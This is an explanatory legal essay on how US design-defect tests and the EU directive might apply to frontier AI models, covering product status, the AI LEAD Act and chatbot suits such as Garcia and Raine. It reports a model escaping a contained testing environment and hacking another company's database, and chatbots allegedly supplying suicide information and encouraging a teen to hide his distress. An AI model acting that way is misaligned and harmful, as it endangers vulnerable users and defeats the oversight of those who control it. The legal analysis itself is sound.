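# Design defect tests as a standard for AI safety duties based on what models can do

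## What makes the design of a product defective in law?

Product liability law determines when the maker or seller of a product must pay for an injury it causes. In the United States, judges made most of this law, state by state, and its hardest cases concern products that left the factory exactly as their makers planned. Such a product may still have a design defect, which is a flaw in the plan that makes every unit built to it not reasonably safe. Courts developed the tests for design defects in cases about cars, lawn mowers and construction machinery, and may now apply them to artificial intelligence. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), state and federal courts have started in the last few years to hear the first large batch of injury suits about general-purpose AI models.

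The same tests might also set the safety duties of companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Those duties could begin once someone shows that a model has a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could cause or substantially help cause severe harm. Or they could begin only after someone is hurt, as liability normally does for products. Either way, much depends on the details of the doctrine, which vary from state to state more than short summaries suggest.

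### Defects and fault

Courts sort product defects into manufacturing defects, warning defects and design defects. A unit has a manufacturing defect if it differs from the maker's design or from other typical units of the line, according to the Judicial Council of California's *1202. Strict Liability* (2003), one of the standard instructions that California judges read to juries. The usual example is a soda bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. A product has a warning defect if users are not told about a danger they would not see for themselves. *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (Tobriner, 1978), a California Supreme Court opinion that later courts still build on, gives the example of a telescope whose instructions did not properly explain how to fit the sun filter.

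Design defects are harder to recognise. Tobriner explains that a court cannot identify one by comparing the unit that hurt someone with the maker's plans or with other units, because they all share the same design. The court therefore needs some other standard to judge the design against.

Liability for a defective design could come from negligence, which is failure to take reasonable care, so a court hearing a negligence claim looks at what the maker did. According to Rane (2024) in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, the question is whether a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have taken a precaution that the defendant skipped and that would have prevented the harm. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless, so a bottler is liable for harm from an exploding bottle even if it inspected its bottles carefully.

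*Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) describes how American law came to impose strict liability for products. In the nineteenth century, an injured person could generally sue only a seller with whom he had a contract. *MacPherson v. Buick*, a 1916 New York decision, removed that barrier, so a driver or even a pedestrian could sue the car's manufacturer for negligence. Mass production then meant that buyers no longer saw how products were made. Judges reasoned that a person hurt by a bottle cannot find out what went wrong on the assembly line, whereas the company can test, keep records and spread the cost of injuries across its prices. California's Supreme Court adopted strict liability in 1963, in a case brought by a man injured when his power lathe let go of a piece of wood.

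### From section 402A to section 2(b)

Two years later the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, put the rule into section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts. A Restatement is a treatise that sums up the law in a field. It is not binding in a state until that state's courts adopt it, and they may adopt only part of it, reword it or later abandon it.

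Section 402A covers a product sold "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to its user. The drafters explained in their commentary that the product had to be more dangerous than an ordinary buyer, with the knowledge common in the community, would expect. This is the basis of the consumer expectations test, under which a design is defective when the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

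Judging a product by what consumers expect works well enough for bottles, but it has two faults when applied to designs. First, makers could escape liability for dangers that anyone could see. The California court had already rejected that result in 1972, when it held that a power mower with an unguarded hole could be defective even if the hole was obvious. Second, buyers often have no definite expectation about complicated products. Tobriner quotes John Wade, a law professor whose 1973 article shaped much of what followed: the consumer "would have no idea how safe the product could be made."

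So courts turned to weighing. The risk-utility test, which California lawyers call the risk-benefit test, finds a design defective when its risks outweigh its benefits, judged mainly against a safer alternative. Wade's article supplied seven factors for the weighing, and many states use his list or a close relative of it. The Arizona version appears in Beene (2026), in *Maywald v. Toyota*, a recent opinion of that state's supreme court. Jurors there consider

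- how useful and desirable the product is,
- whether other, safer products meet the same need,
- how likely an injury is and how serious it would probably be,
- how obvious the danger is,
- what the public commonly knows and expects about it,
- whether a careful user, helped by warnings, could avoid it,
- whether the maker could remove the danger without spoiling the product or making it too expensive.

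Nobody has assigned weights to Wade's factors, so a jury could base almost any verdict on one or another of them. In a note to their model jury instruction on design, the New Jersey Courts report a more specific criticism from the next Restatement, that the factors do not direct the jury precisely enough to the product and the alternative that the plaintiff (the person suing) proposes.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) narrowed the inquiry. Under section 2(b), a plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and that omitting it left the product not reasonably safe. The alternative must have been feasible and available when the product was sold, and must have reduced the risk at acceptable cost. Consumer expectations are no longer a separate test for designs, but they remain one factor to be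 weighed.

Sharkey calls the requirement especially demanding and reports that it has not been widely adopted, although most courts now use some form of risk-utility test. The requirement makes less difference in practice than this suggests. Plaintiffs tend to propose an alternative design whether or not their state requires one, because without it a jury has little to weigh. In *Barker*, decided twenty years before section 2(b), the injured man's experts proposed outriggers to steady the machine, a roll bar, seat belts, an automatic lock for one lever and a "park" position for the transmission.

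### The arithmetic of a saw guard

The economic idea behind the weighing comes from negligence law. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard to look after it. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving the precaution out is negligent when

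B < P × L.

The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* (2003) gives jurors the same idea in words. They weigh what the defendant knew or should have known about the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of safety measures. Few precautions remove a danger completely, so for a design, P has to mean how much the safer version would reduce the probability of harm.

Suppose a company sells a power saw without a blade guard, and 1 user in 5,000 suffers a serious injury over the life of the saw. A guard would cost 20 dollars per saw and cut the chance of injury to 1 in 20,000, a reduction of 0.00015. If an injury costs 100,000 dollars, the guard saves 15 dollars per saw, which is less than its price, so under this test the company may leave it off. If an injury costs 200,000 dollars, the guard saves 30 dollars, and the unguarded saw is defective. The break-even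 injury cost is about 133,000 dollars. For 100,000 saws, the company would spend 2 million dollars on guards to reduce injuries from 20 to 5.

The comparison is between a saw with a guard and a saw without one, not between a saw and no saw. At the higher injury cost, the unguarded saw does 40 dollars of expected harm, and any carpenter would say a saw is worth more than that. If that settled the matter, every useful tool would pass, however cheap the missing guard. The comparison must also count the harm that remains with the guard in place. At the lower injury cost, the unguarded saw does 20 dollars of expected harm. The guard also costs 20 dollars but leaves 5 dollars of that harm in place, so it prevents only 15 dollars of harm, less than its price.

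Actual disputes involve more factors on both sides. Tobriner's list includes the harm an alternative design would do to the product and to its users. Suppose the guard slows every cut, and the average buyer would pay 12 dollars to avoid the nuisance. The burden is now 32 dollars, and even the 200,000-dollar injury no longer justifies the guard. A safety device can also create a new danger. In *Barker*, the manufacturer's experts testified that seat belts would have made the machine more dangerous by slowing an operator who needed to get off in a hurry.

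### Who has to prove what

People seldom agree on numbers like these, so the outcome of a case may depend on who loses when the evidence is unclear. *Barker* is the leading authority for putting that risk on the manufacturer. In 1970, Ray Barker was filling in as the operator of a high-lift loader at a building site in Santa Cruz, with little instruction. He was raising lumber on sharply sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. Other workers shouted at him to jump, and when he did, a piece of falling lumber hit him. The trial judge told the jury that the design was defective only if it was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and the jury found for the manufacturer by ten votes to two.

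The state supreme court reversed the judgment and set out two alternative ways to prove a design defect. A plaintiff can prove that the product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. Or he can prove that the design caused his injury, and the manufacturer then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The manufacturer has to persuade the jury of this, not just produce some evidence for it. Tobriner put this burden on the manufacturer because it has most of the evidence about what else it could have built and at what cost.

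*Products-liability jury instructions* (Peters, 2013) reproduces California jury instruction 1204, which sets out a risk-benefit test for design defects. The plaintiff must first prove that the defendant made or sold the product, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The jury must then decide for the plaintiff unless the defendant proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious the potential harm was, how likely it was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time of manufacture, and the cost and disadvantages of that safer design.

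In the saw example, the jury might be unable to tell whether a typical injury costs closer to 100,000 dollars or 200,000. On the same testimony, the company would lose in California, because it has not shown that the unguarded design was worth its risks, but win under section 2(b), because the injured carpenter has not shown that the guard was worth its price.

Plaintiffs' lawyers in California still prefer the consumer expectations test, Peters writes, because it requires fewer experts and a shorter trial. *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) limited when they can use it. In a collision, a car's front wheel had torn loose and pushed the floor up into the driver's ankles. The California Supreme Court held that people don't learn from ordinary experience how a wheel bracket should behave in such a crash, and that jurors should have weighed risks and benefits instead. The consumer expectations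 test suffices only where everyday experience supports a minimum assumption about safety. The court's examples were gross failures, such as a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight.

The boundary between the consumer expectations and risk-benefit tests is unclear. One California appeal court refused to apply the consumer expectations test when an air bag opened in a slow collision and hurt the driver, while another allowed it when an air bag failed to open in a fast collision. For a novel product, a court will probably require the risks of the design to be weighed against its benefits. In *Harcourt v. Tesla* (2026), which NoticeRegistry reproduces, a two-year-old climbed into a Tesla that his mother had left open with the key fob inside. He pressed the brake, shifted into drive and pinned her against a wall. The mother chose to argue only consumer expectations and gave up the risk-benefit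 theory before trial. The trial judge said she "may be right" that the car was defective but dismissed the case. The appeal court upheld the dismissal because ordinary drivers have no settled assumptions about how a car with that collection of unusual controls and safety systems should respond to a toddler.

Weighing costs against precautions looks a lot like negligence, and Sharkey calls the risk-utility test "negligence-inflected." Tobriner had already answered this objection by saying that jurors judge the condition of the product with hindsight, so a company that acted prudently throughout can still lose. In California, a danger discovered only after the sale can therefore count against the design. Jurors also consider whether a safer alternative was feasible when the company made the product, but only as one factor among several. Section 2(b), by contrast, covers only foreseeable risks.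 Without hindsight or the shifted burden, it is hard to find much practical difference between a defective design and a negligent one.

### Misuse, custom and the state of the art

The trial judge in *Barker* also erred by telling jurors to consider the loader's intended use rather than its reasonably foreseeable use, which includes much careless use. The Supreme Court of California had drawn this distinction in *Cronin v. J.B.E. Olson* (1972), after a metal catch in a bread truck broke during a collision and the bread trays pushed the driver through the windshield. Truck makers must allow for crashes because they are foreseeable, even though nobody intends them. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), jurors applying the consumer expectations test consider a product "used or misused" in a foreseeable way. Misuse defeats a claim completely only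 when the defendant proves that someone abused or altered the product in an unforeseeable way after it left the factory, and that this alone caused the injury. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* also includes this defence in its guidance on warning claims.

Arizona is stricter with plaintiffs, as *Maywald* showed in July 2026. A driver fell asleep in a 2019 Toyota 4Runner, drifted over the centre line and hit the Maywalds' vehicle. They argued that the design was defective because it lacked a lane departure warning, which alerts a driver who is drifting. Toyota did not offer one on that model, even as an option. Beene held that a plaintiff has to prove both that the product was defective, meaning unsafe for normal handling, and that the defect made it unreasonably dangerous. A sleeping driver is not using a car normally, so the claim failed on the first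 requirement and the court did not weigh the design's risks against its benefits. California had rejected the double requirement in *Cronin* because it burdened the injured person too heavily. The Maywalds would probably have got further in California, since any car maker can foresee that some drivers will doze off.

Beene also held that when Arizona juries do weigh risks and benefits, they should weigh those of the product as designed and not compare it with an alternative. That contradicts the reasoning of the saw example. It is unclear how much this holding will change, because the seventh of Arizona's factors is the maker's ability to remove the danger without spoiling the product, and a jury can hardly judge that without imagining a different design.

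A manufacturer may also argue that the state of the art at the time did not allow the safer design. In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corporation* (2018), the Supreme Court of California distinguished the state of the art, or "what can be done", from industry custom, or "what is done". In New Jersey, a manufacturer who proves that no safer design was technically possible wins outright. If one was possible, the jury must still decide whether it was reasonable. California treats feasibility as one factor in weighing a design's risks and benefits.

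Following industry custom is a weaker defense. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio that could have received the storm warnings, and hardly any tug owners supplied one. Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole trade can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution and that courts ultimately decide what care requires.

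*Kim* applied the same point to design defects. William Kim lost control of a 2005 Toyota pickup on a wet mountain road and went over the edge. He argued that stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, should have been standard equipment, and his expert estimated that it would cost $300 to $350 per vehicle. Toyota replied that no competitor fitted it as standard to pickups. The court held that such evidence cannot excuse a design, since every product on the market may share the same defect, but that jurors may hear it as evidence of feasibility and cost. Evidence of industry practice can help either side, and Kim's lawyers pointed out that Toyota had already made the system standard on some of its sport-utility vehicles. The jury found no defect, and the court upheld the verdict.

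Section 2(b) leaves one gap, for products so inherently dangerous that no safer version exists. The Institute's commentary fills it with a narrow exception, under which a court may find a design "manifestly unreasonable", and so defective even without a safer alternative, when the danger is high and the social value very low. The commentary discusses a toy gun that fires hard pellets fast enough to injure a child. Guns that shoot water or ping-pong balls are obvious alternatives, unless buyers want the realism of the hard pellets, in which case the dangerous feature is the one they are paying for. Courts rarely apply the exception, and a product with large and varied benefits would fall well outside it. The example also shows that the way a court describes a product can decide whether an alternative exists, since a "toy gun" has safer alternatives but a "realistic pellet gun" has none.

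### How a frontier model is made

An AI model results from a series of design choices, whether or not a court would call it a product. Ramakrishnan defines a model as a complex mathematical function that maps inputs to outputs. The function has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, a developer runs the model over enormous data sets, including much of the text on the internet, and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. Much of the model's general ability comes from this stage, including abilities that nobody sought. For example, text that helps a model tutor chemistry students may also enable it to help someone commit a poisoning.

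Developers build on that base by fine-tuning the model on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's outputs and adjust its parameters to favour those that score well. This later training improves ability in fields such as programming and also shapes behaviour. Refusal training, for example, teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, but the underlying ability remains.

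At deployment, most companies offer the model through a website or programming interface, with separate filters that screen inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. They also set terms of use and sometimes check who the customer is. Other developers release open-weight models, meaning they publish the parameters, so anyone can run and alter the model without the developer's control or filters.

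A model's abilities, its tendencies and its permitted uses are separate matters. Suppose a model can write working code to attack a hospital's network. If the developer only forbids such requests in its terms, the model will still answer them. If the developer trains the model to refuse, it will usually decline, but a user who finds a way around the refusal gets the code. A tester who asks once, in plain words, and is refused learns something about the model's tendencies but very little about its abilities.

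## Is an AI model a product, and what counts as its design?

Design defect tests apply only to products. The Restatement (Third) defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. It also counts other things, such as electricity, if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. A company that provides a service is generally liable only for negligence. An AI model is not tangible, and people use it both as a tool and in place of a professional adviser, so a court could treat it as either a product or a service. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly settled the question even for ordinary software.

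### What turns on the label

In California, a plaintiff who can claim only negligence cannot use the consumer expectations test or shift the burden of proof. Classifying a model as a product also widens the group of companies that may have to pay, because everyone in the commercial chain from maker to retailer is liable for a defective product. Sharkey points out that this includes component makers, so a developer whose model runs inside another firm's chatbot could be liable for a defective part. The classification matters less in a state that follows section 2(b), since the plaintiff has to prove something close to negligence anyway.

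Product status can also work against the injured person, especially a bystander. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), which Ramakrishnan discusses, people hurt by a weapon that a third party had made from fertiliser sued the manufacturer. A federal appeal court dismissed the product claim because the plaintiffs could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. A court could reason the same way about a model that helped a poisoner, if it also helped chemists as they expected. Ramakrishnan objects that courts should consider the injured person's expectations instead of the buyer's.

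State product liability statutes may create another problem for injured people. Curley (2025), in *Ohio Justices Asked If Product Liability Law Covers Uber, Lyft*, reported on a car accident involving the two companies' ride-hailing apps. A federal judge asked Ohio's supreme court whether the state's statute eliminates the claims even though the apps do not meet its definition of a product. If it does, an injured person could lose the common-law claim without gaining a statutory one.

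### Apps, feeds and chatbots in court

Judges distinguished objects from the information they carry long before chatbots existed. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the book's ideas as a product. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had accepted as products because a navigator uses a chart directly, much like an instrument. Sharkey recounts the case and notes that someone has since been hospitalized because an AI system misidentified a poisonous mushroom. She doubts that liability should depend on whether the system's answer was more like the chart or the book.

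*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the first major ruling on a chatbot, drew a similar distinction within a single app. The case, in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, concerned Sewell Setzer III, who was 14 when he began using Character A.I., an app for conversations with AI characters. He became deeply attached to a character modelled on a figure from *Game of Thrones*, and in February 2024 he died by suicide moments after a last exchange with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants moved to dismiss the case, so the judge had to assume the facts alleged in the complaint were true and decide only whether they could support a claim.

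The defendants argued that the app was a service and that the First Amendment protected the characters' words as speech. Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, images or words as products, but that several had accepted product claims about the app that delivers them. In one of those cases, *Brookes v. Lyft* (Florida trial court, 2022), an injured man blamed the design of Lyft's app for distracting the driver who hit him.

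Some of Garcia's complaints concerned content, such as the sexual nature of the conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. Others concerned design:

- the app did not confirm users' ages,
- it gave them no way to report problems,
- it did not let them exclude indecent content,
- its makers had programmed the characters to use human mannerisms.

Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

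This is one trial judge's reading of Florida law at an early stage of the case, so other courts are free to disagree. No appeal court will review it, since the parties reportedly agreed in January 2026 to settle the case, along with four related ones. A language model's design is also hard to separate from its output. Conway counted the mannerisms as design, even though they included stuttering and sounds like "Uhm", which are part of the output. The distinction seems to depend on whether the plaintiff objects to a general trait of the system or to the message of a particular exchange.

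That distinction would matter in a case about a dangerous capability. Suppose a model explains how to prepare a toxin and a user follows the explanation to poison someone. If the victim's family objects to the explanation itself, their claim is about information, as the mushroom hunters' was. If they object that the developer released the model without a filter for such requests, their claim looks more like the one about the missing age check. *Garcia* therefore probably helps plaintiffs who object to absent safeguards more than those who object to the information a model can provide.

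The Missouri Court of Appeals went further in *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025), a case about an app that is not AI. The case arose from the death of Andrew Ameer, a Lyft driver in St. Louis. According to his mother's petition, two minors opened an account with a false name, a false email address and an anonymous form of payment, then ordered a ride so they could steal the car. One of them shot him. She alleged that the app was defective because it did not verify passengers' identities or ages. The trial judge ruled that an app is not a product and dismissed her product claims. That ruling defeated even her negligent design claim, which in Missouri also requires a product.

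The appeal court reversed. Missouri judges had refused to treat a scouting programme, medical services and the supply of electricity as products, but had accepted cigarettes and aeroplane parts. The court found that the app did not closely resemble either group. The app arranged a service, but Lyft had also designed it and released it to the general public, so Lyft was best placed to control the risks created by its design choices. One of the three judges dissented on the product claims and criticised the majority's view of where the alleged defect arose, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Missouri State Appellate Panel Allows Plaintiff to State a Claim* (2025). The petition also alleged that Lyft already verified passengers in other states. Like Toyota's stability control on its sport-utility vehicles, that would be evidence that a safer design was feasible.

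The rulings on social media conflict, even within California. Young users and their families filed thousands of suits claiming that the platforms' designs were addictive. Judges handled the suits in two groups, one in state court and one in federal court. In 2023 the state judge held that the platforms were not products. She reasoned that product law is meant for static things, while each user has a different experience of a platform, and that applying the law to platforms would be like fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole." The federal judge declined to classify whole platforms and considered each feature separately, asking whether it resembled a physical object or was closer to ideas and expression. Under that approach, parental controls, limits on session length and appearance-altering filters could qualify as products.

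Other courts applying California law have also disagreed about whether an app is a product. In *The platform is the product* on SCOCAblog, Morgan Mitruka describes a suit by families whose children died after buying fentanyl through Snapchat. The judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims proceed. Two California state courts have treated Uber's app as part of a transport service, while a federal court applying California law called it a product.

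Mitruka thinks the state judge confused the content people see with the system that selects it. Every user gets the same recommendation software, just as every buyer gets the same hammer, whatever they build with it. This argument is even stronger for AI models, because every customer uses the same model parameters until the developer updates them. Sharkey makes a related distinction between mass-marketed software, which the Restatement treats as a good, and custom software, which it treats as a service. On that view, ChatGPT is a product, but an agent trained on one law firm's files to imitate its work may be a service.

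The product argument failed in the state litigation and those claims never reached the jury, but in March 2026 a California jury still found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users. Whether something counts as a product therefore matters most when negligence is hard to prove. Frontier models probably have a good chance of qualifying as products when companies sell access to the public, but this view rests mostly on early rulings about apps, and none of those judges had to decide whether a model's parameters themselves have a design.

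### Designed or discovered

Ramakrishnan argues that much of a model has no design in the usual sense, because its parameters, or weights, are "discovered rather than designed." Programmers write conventional software piece by piece, making many conscious choices. Engineers choose a model's architecture, the high-level structure that organises its parameters, but not the individual weights. These start out more or less random, and pretraining adjusts them automatically.

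Some complaints still fit design defect doctrine. Developers give a model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions on how to behave. If the prompt told the model to put great weight on pleasing users, and the model then endorsed a user's delusions, the plaintiff could identify the prompt as a design choice and propose a different one. But suppose the prompt was faultless, and the developer tested too little and missed a hidden tendency in the model. Under California's design defect instruction, jurors would still have to consider an alternative design. Ramakrishnan thinks this would confuse them, or at best be a roundabout way of asking how much testing the developer should have done. Jurors would consider that question directly under the negligence instruction.

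He finds another problem in how companies run their models after release. An employee who reviews suspicious activity for a developer may overlook a customer who is planning a cyberattack, and no change to the model would address that failure. If a second AI model does the reviewing, the product claim may depend on whether that model counts as a component of what the company sold, which could depend on technical details unrelated to safety.

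In a 2024 article that Ramakrishnan quotes, Sharkey took the opposing view that developers' choices, from setting hyperparameters (the adjustable settings of the training process) to cleaning data and testing models, could support a product claim. On this view, nobody needs to have chosen the weights, because people chose the process that produced them. Ramakrishnan accepts that such choices can serve as evidence but argues that the product framework will sometimes distort their importance. He adds that the confusion may spread to a negligence claim in the same trial, because courts check that the two verdicts are consistent. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeal court held that a jury could not find a car's design free of defects and also find that the company had designed it negligently.

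The choice of question can change who wins. Suppose a model has a hidden tendency to give dangerous medical advice. A proper round of testing would have had a 50 percent chance of revealing it, and retraining would then have had a 90 percent chance of removing it. If the plaintiff's complaint is the missing tests, the chance that they would have prevented the injury is

0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45,

which falls short of more likely than not. (Courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear, as Ramakrishnan notes.) If the complaint is the design, the jury compares the released model with a retrained one, and the relevant figure is 0.9. Jurors in California judge designs with hindsight, so it would not matter whether anyone would have found the tendency in time.

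If retraining could fix a flaw, California jurors would therefore have a workable question that favours the plaintiff. Ramakrishnan's objection is stronger under section 2(b), where the risk must be foreseeable and the adequacy of testing matters again. It is strongest when human reviewers fail, because there is no better model to propose. Even when retraining could fix the flaw, an expert cannot swap one part of a model as Barker's experts could add a roll bar. Retraining may change other behaviour too, so the plaintiff would need some evidence of what the safer model would lose.

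### The definition in the AI LEAD Act

A statute could settle both questions. U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. Their announcement, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, describes the bill as creating a federal right to bring product liability claims when an AI system causes harm. The bill defines an AI system as a "covered product", so courts would not have to decide whether it is a service.

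Its definition of design also covers most of what Ramakrishnan excludes from the term. Design means the system's intended or known material characteristics. It includes the usual result of the development process, "including unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", as well as the selection of training data, training, testing, auditing and fine-tuning. A developer could not defend itself by saying that nobody intended a dangerous ability to emerge. The wording does leave some room to argue that a rare behaviour was neither known nor a "usual result" of the developer's process.

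Under section 101(a), claimants can prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care over the design, that it failed to take reasonable care over warnings, that it broke an express promise about the product, or that it sold or distributed the product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. The last ground imposes strict liability, much as section 402A does.

Section 101(b) closely follows section 2(b) of the later Restatement. It requires a claimant who alleges a defective design to prove a reasonable alternative design, unless the design is "manifestly unreasonable", which the bill does not define. A court may also infer a defect from the incident itself, if such incidents ordinarily result from defects and this one was not caused solely by something else.

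The alternative-design requirement is untidily drafted, because it refers to the reasonable care route but not to the strict liability route. A claimant with no alternative design to offer might therefore sue under strict liability and argue that the requirement does not apply. Developers would answer that it covers any claim of defective design. The outcome would matter a great deal for hidden capabilities, because strict liability without this requirement would be much harsher than most states' current law.

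Product suits typically concern physical injury and property damage, but the bill's definition of harm also includes financial and reputational injury, mental anguish, emotional distress, and any distortion of a person's behaviour that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. It also covers losses that follow from another person's injury, such as the loss of a spouse's companionship. The claimant must always prove that the defect or carelessness was a proximate cause of harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to recognise. Evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon would not be enough, because the bill requires actual harm even though its definition of design includes capabilities.

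The bill has made little progress. In mid-2026 the legislative tracker BillTrack50 still listed its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025 as the last action. Another tracker, PolicyRisk, records that Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as cosponsors in March 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

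### The European directive

The European Union has already classed software as a product in its new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. The directive replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until the same date to write it into national law. Older products stay under the old rules.

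The recitals list AI systems as an example of software, and it doesn't matter whether customers install the software or use it through the cloud. The recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, so European judges may have to draw a distinction like the one in *Garcia*.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Ramakrishnan notes that the 1985 version also referred to what "a person" may expect, which arguably protects bystanders better than a test based on consumers. Courts consider all the circumstances, among them

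- the product's design, features and instructions,
- its reasonably foreseeable use,
- the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release,
- relevant safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity,
- the specific needs of the people it is meant for.

Claimants do not have to propose an alternative design, though one would be useful evidence. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. After release, a company that still controls its software may also be liable for a harmful update or for failing to supply a necessary one.

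The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but several presumptions make the case easier to prove. A court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. They may help an injured person with no access to a model's training records more than a favourable definition of design would.

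Companies can still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The standard is objective, so a developer could not escape liability by saying it missed a defect because it skipped a test that others knew how to run. The directive covers a narrower range of damage than the AI LEAD Act. It includes death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain losses of property and data, but not purely financial loss.

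### Models that nobody sold

American product liability requires a sale or some other commercial distribution, so it does not cover several ways a frontier model could do serious harm. Ramakrishnan's first example is stolen weights. If a developer guards a model poorly and an employee steals it and uses it to kill people, no product claim arises because the developer has not distributed anything. Negligence law can still apply. In a 2008 case about anthrax, Florida's supreme court held that someone who possesses such a substance has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use.

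The same gap appears when a developer transfers weights without selling them. It might fail to protect a model on the way to a government body for classified testing, or give a copy to an outside tester without checking whether the tester's staff are trustworthy. In one real transfer, OpenAI employees carried a model's weights into Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, with an armed escort.

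Internal use may matter most, because developers often run their most capable models themselves before offering them to anyone else. Ramakrishnan imagines a company that uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on public message boards, where it encourages a man's psychotic delusions about his brother, whom the man then attacks. The brother has no product liability claim because nobody sold or distributed the model. In a real case in July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped a contained testing environment and hacked into another company's database.

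Open-weight models are harder to classify. A developer that publishes weights to attract customers to its other services may be distributing them commercially, since the Restatement includes companies that hand out products for promotional purposes. Publishing weights with no commercial motive almost certainly doesn't qualify. The European directive likewise exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Yet the danger to a bystander is the same whether or not the developer had a commercial motive, and nobody can recall the weights once they are public.

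Courts could define distribution more broadly, as they did when they extended product liability to companies that lease goods. Ramakrishnan warns that this would make the wrong people liable. If giving away software counts as distribution, a hobbyist who downloads a free model and builds it into a small public application becomes part of the chain of distribution and is strictly liable for the developer's defect, unless courts create another exception.

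The AI LEAD Act would close only part of the gap. Its definition of a developer includes a company that builds a system for its own commercial use, and its reasonable care claim does not itself require a sale. But the strict liability claim concerns the product's condition "at the time of sale or distribution", and the alternative-design requirement refers to the same moment. A company that kept its model in-house could argue that it never sold or distributed the model.

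## What safer designs have the chatbot lawsuits proposed?

Most injury suits against AI developers so far involve models that companies offered to the public and users who came to harm after long conversations with them. The complaints propose safer designs, which give some idea of what a reasonable alternative design might mean for a chatbot. But a complaint contains only one side's allegations, and the known ruling in the main group of cases against OpenAI is procedural.

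### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges that he came to treat the chatbot as his closest confidant, and that its replies encouraged him to hide his distress from his family and gave him detailed information about suicide methods. The model was GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

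The Raines claim a design defect under both of California's tests. Under the consumer expectations test, they argue that nobody expects a chatbot to win a child's trust and then supply such information during a crisis. They also argue that the design's risks outweighed its benefits, and they list three defects:

- OpenAI gave the model conflicting instructions, which kept it from recognising suicide planning,
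- the system did not automatically end conversations about self-harm,
- OpenAI built in features to keep users talking, which encouraged dependence.

The Raines allege that the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models' behaviour, gave GPT-4o conflicting instructions. It had to refuse requests about self-harm, but also to "assume best intentions" and not ask users what they intended. Consistent rules would be an inexpensive alternative, though the family would need evidence that the model would have followed them.

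The Raines' best argument for feasibility is that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics and film scripts, so it could have done the same for self-harm. Kim's lawyers made the same kind of argument about Toyota's stability control. But the Raines claim slightly more than their examples show. In one, ChatGPT declined to provide the text of a book. In another, it declined to create an image of a public figure and offered to help with something else. Neither reply ended the conversation, so the examples are good evidence that OpenAI could have made the model refuse more firmly, but weaker evidence that it had a working way to end a conversation.

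The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for signs of self-harm, flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but that this triggered no intervention. The software gave a score of zero to the last photograph he sent, hours before his death. A system that judged each message separately would have missed the danger, so a safer design would also have had to consider his earlier messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI already had the technology to analyse whole conversations.

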